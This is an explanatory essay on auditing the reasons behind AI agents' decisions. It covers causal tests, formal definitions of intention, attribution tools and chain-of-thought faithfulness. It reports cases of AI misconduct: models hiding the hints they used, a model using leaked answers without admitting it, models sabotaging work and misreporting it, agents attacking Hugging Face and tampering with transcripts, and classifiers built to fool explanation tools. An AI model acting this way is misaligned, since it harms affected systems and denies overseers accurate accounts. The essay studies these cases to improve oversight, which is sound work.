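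To show the absurdity, Kozlovski imagines software that advises a commander on how to deal with a mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions. A program could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the ideal punishment to two decimal places, but nobody should think the calculation proves that punishment right.

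A defender of tracking can reply that a system doesn't need to find a single right answer. Suppose the triage agent has one free bed and two patients. An old man has a moderate risk of a heart attack, and a young woman is in terrible pain but not in danger. The agent gives the bed to the man. It would have given it to the woman if his tests had been clean, or if hers had shown something dangerous. By the definition Baum and colleagues use, it tracks those reasons, even if the reasons would have allowed either choice.

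This reply saves tracking, but it allows a bad ground to decide close cases. The agent may have chosen the man because it expected him to leave the bed sooner, or because it favours men. Either way, any cardiologist could defend his admission, and the agent would pass a test of whether it responds to medical reasons. A doctor who favours a man in a close call makes one questionable decision, but software applies the same tie-breaker every time, so after a thousand close calls the hospital has an admissions policy that nobody chose.

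One remedy is for people to choose the tie-breaker openly, by picking one of several reasonable ways of weighing the reasons and admitting that the others were reasonable too. Ruth Chang makes the more ambitious proposal that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it, as somebody might by deciding to be a musician. It is doubtful that software could do this, and a hospital might not want it to. The system could also make no recommendation in these cases, but Kozlovski points out that this could make it nearly useless if such cases are common. Kozlovski believes they are, but the evidence is mostly philosophers' examples, and Kozlovski calls for real case studies.

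A reason for choosing one option may not explain why it was chosen over another, and this gap matters most for whoever has to explain the decision. Kozlovski describes a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but pears are sweet, and the planner does not rank creaminess above sweetness. Nobody needs a fuller explanation for a choice of fruit, but if a system recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant, a doctor who cites only the chosen patient's age has not explained why the other patient, who had different advantages, should wait. Kozlovski thinks that knowing the decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons may be enough to settle who is to blame. To answer for the decision, the doctor would also need to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

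Even if a ground does not settle the choice, an assessor can ask whether it should have counted at all. The positions in these disputes require different tests for this.

| Test: the ground must be | Example of a ground that fails | Who requires it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | A clean blood test that belongs to another patient | Objectivists about what one ought to do | Perspectivists, if the evidence was good |
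| Supported by the evidence | "No sign of heart trouble", from an agent that never opened the file | Decision theorists, and perspectivists who go by the evidence | Objectivists, when they ask which option was best |
| Relevant, not just correlated | A chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung | Anyone who expects conditions to change; US courts, once a practice has an unequal effect | Anyone who needs accuracy only on similar cases |
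| Permitted | An employee's sex as a guide to the cost of her pension | US law on disparate treatment; Rubel and colleagues, who also object to some lawful grounds | Anyone who judges by accuracy alone |
| Intelligible | A pattern of pixels that nobody can see | Robbins, for decisions that need an explanation; Kozlovski, where a person must answer for the decision | Babic and colleagues, if the model is reliable and its decisions justifiable |

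## Causal tests of what a decision depended on

To apply any of these standards, an auditor has to find out what the agent relied on. The most direct way is to change one factor, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes. If the triage agent would have kept the man with clean tests on an evening with plenty of free beds, then the bed shortage made a difference to his discharge. Nobody can rerun a nurse's decision from last Tuesday, but an auditor can often rerun a program's. (Investigators have also replayed real incidents with some details changed, as the next section describes.)

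A few well-chosen changes to the circumstances can distinguish purposes that led to the same action. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, imagine a self-driving car that detects another car signalling a right turn and enters a junction without having right of way. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car may have been driving reasonably, it may have been indifferent to the risk, or somebody may have designed it to cause crashes, perhaps for the insurance money. Two questions can distinguish these cases. The first is whether a different signal could have made the self-driving car stay put. The second is whether, if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, it would have waited to lure that car into its path. Only the first answer is yes for the reasonable car, only the second is yes for the car designed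 to crash, and both are no for the indifferent car.

Judson and colleagues built a tool that answers such questions by translating the program's code into logical formulas. It can cover a range of situations, such as every position of the other car along a stretch of road, and either prove that the car would have stopped in all of them or produce one in which it would not have. Investigators don't have to guess which cases to try, but the method takes far more computing than ordinary testing, which limits the size of the programs they can examine.

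### Drawing the decision

Structural causal models make the idea of changing one factor precise. Such a model gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its causes and from chance. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. An influence diagram adds a decision, which the agent makes by following some policy, and the agent's utility. The triage case needs only a few arrows:

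- The state of the man's heart affects his test results.
- The test results and the number of free beds feed into the decision.
- The decision affects the number of free beds later that night.
- The decision and the state of his heart affect his welfare.

The last arrow into utility runs from the man's welfare for the careful agent and from the free beds later that night for the bed-target agent.

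An auditor can change the test results or the initial number of beds to find out what information the agent used, and can change what follows from the decision to find out what the agent was trying to achieve.

### What an agent intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using interventions on what follows a decision. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer had been going to pay him anyway, he would have had no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

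Similarly, suppose a bed will come free tonight whether or not the man with chest pain goes home. The careful agent will still discharge him, to spare him a needless night on the ward. The bed-target agent no longer has any reason to discharge him, so its intention was to free a bed.

The rough version fails when an agent has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to friends and get a tax deduction. Say that each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5. If one benefit were guaranteed, she would still donate to get the other two, so the rough version implies that she intended none of them. But if any two were guaranteed, she would keep her money. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes:

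1. Work out the expected utility of the policy the agent followed, π.
2. Choose another policy it could have followed, π′.
3. Choose a set of outcomes, Y, and a set of circumstances, W. Work out the expected utility of π′ on the assumption that, in those circumstances, Y turns out just as it would have under π.
4. Check whether π′ is now at least as good:

   EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y in W as it would be under π)

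5. Check that no smaller choice of Y or W would have been enough. If so, the agent intended the outcomes in Y in the circumstances in W.

The last step excludes side effects, such as the donor starting to receive the charity's newsletter. All the calculations use the agent's own beliefs about the world. So if a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, even if the pedestrian turns out to be his uncle.

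The main example in Ward and colleagues is a program that recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the program knows which. Users watch any video that matches their taste, and any addictive video whatever their taste. The program could show everyone addictive videos, match each user's taste, or show everyone comedies, which only half of them would watch.

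| Policy | Comedy fans | Drama fans | Average | Average if drama fans were sure to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive videos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the program shows addictive videos. This works better than always showing comedy only because it gets drama fans to watch. If drama fans were sure to watch anyway, comedy would work just as well, so the program intended to make them watch. Comparing addictive videos with always showing drama shows, in the same way, that the program intended to make comedy fans watch.

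However, a program that matched each user's taste would have the same intention as the manipulative one. To tell the two programs apart, an auditor has to change a user's taste. Only the program that matches tastes will then recommend something else.

### The earlier definition

Ward and colleagues revised a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The earlier definition uses much the same test to find which variables an agent meant to influence, such as whether the user watches. The intended result is then the best one the agent considered possible.

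The earlier definition fails if some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program more than any other outcome. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep, but the definition implies that it intended this because it is the best possible result. The definition also implies that the program did not intend to make anyone watch while awake, although it chose its policy for that reason. Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by asking which outcomes, in which circumstances, account for the choice. Users who fall asleep do so under every policy, so the last step excludes them. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

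Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related problem, that it sounds odd to say someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5 million. They suggest that "hopes" is the better word when success is unlikely.

### Tests on learned agents

An auditor rarely knows an agent's utilities, and choices alone may not reveal them. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based only on behaviour. The auditor fixes an outcome in the agent's environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent finds the best policy in every altered environment and never follows a policy that is merely as good as the alternative. Real agents may not meet these conditions. For example, a bed-target agent might keep discharging people when a bed is already free, because doing so does not lower its utility.

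They first applied the test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which indicates that it had been pursuing the coin.

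Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

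In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The researchers meant to change only what the user already knew, but they probably changed something else too, because the added sentence named the explosive. The name may have made GPT-4 register what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either effect could explain the refusal without the strange conclusion that the test otherwise suggests, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

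The definition also presupposes a system that adapts its behaviour to reach some end. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system does this, which they call functional intentionality. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points for each of five features:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of consequences
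- volition, or acting without a prompt
- commitment to a plan over time, despite interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

The average score determines one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or higher). Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, which is level 3. A law firm might then require a lawyer to approve the contracts' key clauses.

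This is a proposal for deciding how much oversight a system needs. Chiappetta and Mahari have not validated it, and they warn that human scorers may disagree and that systems may behave differently under evaluation. The average can also hide a missing feature, since a system with full marks on four features and none for coherence would score 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant. Even a perfect score would not identify the ground of a decision, because the careful agent and the bed-target agent could pursue their different goals with equal foresight and persistence.

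### When either reason would have been enough

Changing one factor at a time fails to show what a decision depended on when more than one factor was enough to produce it. Suppose a third triage agent discharges patients if they are at low risk or if beds are short. A fourth discharges patients only if both are true. All four would discharge the man with clean tests on a crowded evening.

| Agent | Clean tests, beds short | Abnormal test, beds short | Clean tests, beds free | Abnormal test, beds free |
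|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Discharge | Keep in | Discharge | Keep in |
| Bed target | Discharge | Discharge | Keep in | Keep in |
| Either reason is enough | Discharge | Discharge | Discharge | Keep in |
| Needs both reasons | Discharge | Keep in | Keep in | Keep in |

An auditor has to change both the test result and the number of free beds to show that the third agent's decision depended on them. If the auditor only makes the one test abnormal, the agent still discharges the man. It also discharges him if the auditor restores the test and frees some beds, so changing one factor at a time makes it look as if neither mattered.

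Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed their definition of intention to handle cases where either of two outcomes would be reason enough to act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death has a utility of 50 for him. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore imply, absurdly, that he intended neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed anyway, so he intended both.

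Testing sets of factors quickly becomes a lot of work. A chart with 20 entries has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that identifying intentions is intractable in general, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent. Ward and colleagues did not try to check every set in their CoinRun analysis. An auditor who already suspects that the bed target influenced the decision can avoid most of this work by giving the agent abnormal test results, which don't support discharge, and then varying the number of beds.

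Even the full table cannot show which reason the third agent used that night. It might look at the tests first and check the beds only if a test is abnormal, or it might start with the beds, and its decisions would be the same in all four columns either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but she still broke it. The theory of causation they use identifies her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. An auditor could do the same with a record of which check the agent ran. The hospital would need that record to explain the man's discharge truthfully, but it can tell that the agent is dangerous without it, because either version will send home a patient with an abnormal test on a crowded evening.

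The result can also depend on which variables the investigator includes in the model. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and either the grades or the job would be reason enough to study. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the definition implies that she intended only the grades. If the model includes a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the definition implies that she intended to get the job as well.

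### How much each concept moves a language model

A language model's input is a block of text without separate variables, so researchers first have to decide what to change. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) automated this step.

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's age.
2. The second model rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept and leave everything else alone.
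3. The model under study answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times.
4. The researchers measure how far its answers shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the distribution of answers stays the same. (With natural logarithms, a shift from 50–50 to 88–12 would score about 0.32.)
5. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, a statistical model pools the results, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size across questions.

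They did this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. In one medical question, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. For Claude, removing the statement that she was alert and oriented had an effect of 0.32, compared with 0.10 for her refusal of treatment and 0.07 for her vital signs. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state but nearly always mentioned the other two. For GPT-4o, none of the three had an effect above 0.04.

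The size of a concept's effect doesn't show how the concept influenced the answer. In one of the stereotype questions, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, while what each man was doing had an effect of only 0.03. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, but when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. This pattern suggests caution rather than prejudice against the poor, and Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model to be cautious when a question mentions social identity.

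The method changes one concept at a time, so it can miss a concept's influence when other concepts are enough to support the same decision. If a patient's chart contains both a normal blood test and a cardiologist's note that the heart is undamaged, deleting either one may not change the decision, because the other still supports it. Matton and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several together.

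### Changing more than one thing

Every edit to a text also changes its wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself good evidence of gender bias.

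They recommend comparing each edit with paraphrases that change about the same share of the text, because larger rewordings alter more answers. They repeated an earlier study of medical triage, in which models had to decide whether patients could manage at home, needed to see a doctor or needed further resources such as laboratory tests. The earlier study had concluded that patients' gender and style of writing influenced the models. When the edits were compared with paraphrases, only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant, and none of the five involved gender. All five involved the smaller of two models and messages with added exclamations and words like "really".

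Repeating the same question many times does not solve this problem. In the triage study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model had effects larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than those of paraphrasing. Matton and colleagues' estimates may therefore also partly reflect wording.

The comparison can still detect effects of gender. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time. They also found bias when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female reliably lowered the odds of "professor", although it rarely changed the answer. Their triage results do not prove that gender has no effect, because the study used only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning.

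Other edits produce cases that the agent would rarely encounter. If an auditor deletes the blood tests from the man's chart, the agent may keep him in the hospital because no competent hospital would discharge somebody with chest pain and no results. That would show how the agent handles missing data. To find out whether it relies on the tests, the auditor would do better to make the results abnormal.

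It can also be unclear what else should change when a fact is edited. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created texts for which they could calculate the effects of such changes. For example, they specified equations in which an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and had GPT-4o write a personal statement from the resulting facts. To change the gender, they recalculated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the statement again. They then tested how well eight methods estimated the effects of these changes on five models that screened applicants, diagnosed diseases or predicted workplace violence.

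Having a language model edit the text put two effects in the right order only 49% of the time, about as well as guessing. The best method was right 74% of the time. It found the most similar existing text in which the concept already had the new value, instead of editing the text.

These results count against edits only for some purposes. Editing an applicant's statement is the wrong way to find out how she would have done if she had been born male, since that might also have changed her education and career. But a test of whether the software marked her down for being a woman should leave her qualifications exactly as they are.

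Toker and colleagues also found that GPT-4o responded less strongly to an applicant's gender and age than the other four models did, which they attribute to training against bias. But it responded more strongly than the others to a nurse's race when predicting violence at work, so an auditor should not assume a model that ignores a characteristic in one task will ignore it in another.

### Causes that are not reasons

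A well-designed test can still find a cause that was not a reason. The software fault that files a discharge order whenever a clean result comes in would pass the same test as the careful agent, because in both cases an abnormal result would prevent the order. Davidson's unnerved climber raises the same problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the climber had no alternative at that moment, so he did not let go intentionally. This seems right, but an investigator would already have to know that he could not have held on.

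Changing the consequences of the decision can help distinguish the careful agent from the fault. If the hospital guaranteed that staying would cause the man no harm, inconvenience or expense, the careful agent would have no reason to send him home. The fault would still produce the order, because it had no goal.

An auditor of a language model can also check whether the effect depends on a fact's meaning rather than its wording. "Both blood tests were normal" and "neither blood test showed heart damage" should have the same effect on the discharge decision, wherever they appear in the chart. A note that the laboratory swapped the samples should cancel that effect. If the agent passes these checks, it is at least responding to what the tests indicate about the man's heart.

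## What an agent's explanations, reasoning text and internal states reveal

Causal tests work only on factors that an auditor thinks to change. The auditor might get the idea of changing the number of beds from a tool that explains the agent's decisions, from the agent's reasoning text, or from the activity inside its network. Any of these can also mislead the auditor about the ground of the decision.

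### Explanations fitted afterwards

Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, explain single outputs of a model without looking inside it. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016).

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by changing random entries in a patient's chart.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
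4. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The weights are the explanation.

In "Why Should I Trust You?", Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the picture. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it at first, but only three still did after LIME, the paper's method for explaining predictions, highlighted the snow.

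Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a comparison set of cases and reveals the facts of the present case one at a time. Each fact gets credit for the change in the output when it is revealed. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders:

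credit of fact i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of facts revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S are fixed and the others vary as they do in the comparison set.

The four triage agents from the previous section all discharge the man with clean tests on a crowded evening. A discharge counts as 1 and keeping the patient counts as 0. Suppose half of the patients in the comparison set have clean tests and, independently, beds are short for half of them. The agent that needs only one of the two reasons then discharges 75% of these patients, an average of 0.75. Revealing the man's clean tests first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25, and revealing the bed shortage then adds nothing. In the other order, the bed shortage adds 0.25 and the clean tests add nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each reason is credited with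 0.125.

| Agent | Average output | Credit for clean tests | Credit for bed shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bed target | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either reason is enough | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Needs both reasons | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

SHAP easily separates the careful agent from the bed-target agent. But for each of the other two agents, it divides the credit equally between the two facts, even though only one of these agents will send home a patient with an abnormal test on a crowded evening. An auditor could work out the rule from the averages when there are only two facts, but far too many rules would fit the averages for a real chart with 20 entries. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and some similar methods can be no better than guessing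 at predicting how the model would respond to a changed feature.

The credits also depend on the comparison set. Suppose the auditor uses records from last winter, when beds were short every evening. The bed-target agent discharged everyone that winter, so its average output is already 1 and the bed shortage gets no credit. That is correct as a comparison with other winter patients, because the agent treated this man the same way, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that the bed target didn't influence the decision.

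LIME's formula is also a second model, so it can match the first model's outputs near a particular case while using a different feature, such as race in place of age and criminal history. The altered copies may also be unlike any real case. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building classifiers that decided by race when a record looked real, and by some harmless feature when it looked like one of the tools' artificial copies. The explanations then pointed to the harmless feature.

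Few hospitals will face a developer who is trying to fool the auditor. When the developer is honest, LIME and SHAP are an easy way to find factors that may have influenced a decision. If SHAP attributes part of a decision to the bed shortage, the auditor knows to vary the bed shortage in a proper test, but a low score is not a reason to skip the test.

### Reasoning text

An agent built on a language model usually writes a chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. This looks like much better evidence than a formula fitted afterwards, because the agent writes the text before deciding and reads it while deciding, so the text can affect the decision. Researchers have tested the text's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what produced the decision, mostly by adding a ground for the decision themselves and checking whether it appears in the text.

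In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention a bias in the prompt when explaining their answers. In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models chose the favoured answer more often and argued for it, and biases like these lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that went along with the bias, and only one mentioned it.

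Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours the answer and a note that gives it as information from unauthorised access to a computer system.
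3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges using the hint.
5. Correct for switches that would have happened anyway. If 40% of answers move to the hinted option and 4% move to each of the others, about a tenth of the switches to the hinted option are probably chance.

Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint came from unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

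Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A triage agent rewarded for freeing beds might likewise learn to discharge patients to free beds and never write down that reason.

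These are good experiments, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. (The concept-effect estimates in the previous section extend the idea to facts that were in the question all along.) But they test an unusually easy kind of influence, since a model can copy an answer without thinking. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried hints that a model had to work to decode. The models then nearly always wrote out the decoding in their chain of thought. So a reader can trust a chain of thought more when the suspected ground would take some working out, like a plan with several steps, than when it is as simple as "beds are short, so discharge him".

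Researchers can also test whether the reasoning text affects the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If the triage agent still discharges the man when its chain of thought is cut off before it discusses his tests, then that discussion did not produce the discharge.

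The account an agent gives its user can be worse evidence of its grounds than its reasoning text. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the two for some of Anthropic's 2026 models. It looked at cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotaging the work and the model continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and its account of the work conflicted in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. A hospital that keeps an agent's discharge letters but not its reasoning text may therefore lose the better evidence of why the agent made its decisions.

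### Internal states

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it picks the next word. Everything the model relies on has to pass through these activations, but they are hard to interpret.

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a method called circuit tracing on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement for parts of the network from units that people can usually interpret, such as one that is active when the text concerns Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which units contributed to which others and to the answer. They then altered activations in the original network to check whether the effects matched the graph. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to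 go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Their most useful example here is a simple sum. The model correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph shows two lines of work going on at once:

- One estimates the size of the answer from the rough size of the two numbers, and gets something near 92.
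- The other looks only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model has read many explanations of it. Its explanation correctly justifies the answer but describes a method the model did not use. The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If the graph is right, suppressing the units for the last digits should spoil the last digit and leave the rough size intact. With the carrying method, losing track of the ones column may make the tens wrong too.

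Another example is a hint experiment that also examines the model's internal states. A user asks the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and says that he worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It writes that the cosine is about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, which looks like a check of his work. The graph shows that the model got the 0.8 by working backwards from his answer to a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Someone reading only the chain of thought would see a calculation with one doubtful step and couldn't tell that the model had started from the answer.

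Circuit tracing has serious limits. The researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Even a short prompt took them a lot of work to understand, and an agent may take thousands of steps before it does anything that needs investigating.

One of the quicker, rougher methods is to translate activations directly into words. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had come across the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read, and it gave a result without admitting this. The translation of its internal state included "if I give the exact correct answer based on a leak, that's suspicious". If the translation is right, the answer rested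 on the leak. But the translation is itself an explanation and could be fluent but wrong, so the auditor still needs to remove the leaked number, from the database or from the activations, and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Asking the model about itself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether models can read their own activations by planting the activation pattern for a concept in a model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the best settings. It almost never reported a planted thought when there was none, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

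In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also planted the pattern for bread in the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. The model's answers about what it intended therefore seem to depend on something in its earlier state. Its stated reasons can still be wrong even when it is right that the concept was there.

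In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues studied a problem closer to the hospital's. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, giving each version randomly chosen weights for features like ceiling height. The models saw examples of choices but were never shown the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered to them, they gave answers that tracked the real weights fairly well. Training them to report the weights made their answers more accurate, even for new kinds of choice. A triage agent might therefore give a useful estimate of how much weight it gives to beds. However, these models had no reason to hide anything, because they hadn't been taught that it was wrong to consider features like ceiling height.

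In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when asked afterwards about the incident it was involved in. It was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Another model, which Anthropic uses only for research, acknowledged that its reasoning in a separate incident had been biased. Readings of Mythos 5's activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

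### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever records it left. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

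Two of the investigators were from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The case against the obvious guess is that, within hours of making contact, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. By the previous section's test for intention, an agent cannot be acting to bring about an outcome that is already guaranteed. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as intended, and they held back because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had got in some other way. Information about the scorer was therefore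 very useful to them.

As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the belief was false, because OpenAI had not included such a check and the agents could simply have submitted their answers. An investigator who knew only how the test really worked would have seen no point in what the agents did. Their ground for doing it was a mistaken belief, which the investigators could find only in what the agents wrote.

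The messages are better evidence than most explanations because agents wrote them to each other to get work done, and other agents acted on them. A story made up for an auditor would be hard to fit to the messages, private reasoning and later actions of hundreds of agents. The transcripts also show that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their tasks, which rules out the excuse that they thought it was part of their work.

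Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their records lack a small fraction of the relevant communication. They had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were inaccurate in places because agents had interfered with them, although all the inaccuracies the investigators saw were small. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

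Individual attackers also may not have shared the motive for the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent (with a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%). If asked why it took a particular step, one of these agents might have honestly answered that another agent had told it to. To prevent the next attack, investigators need to know how many agents cared about the scorer and how many just did as other agents asked, because better information about scoring would stop only the first group.

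### Whether a false belief explains an attack

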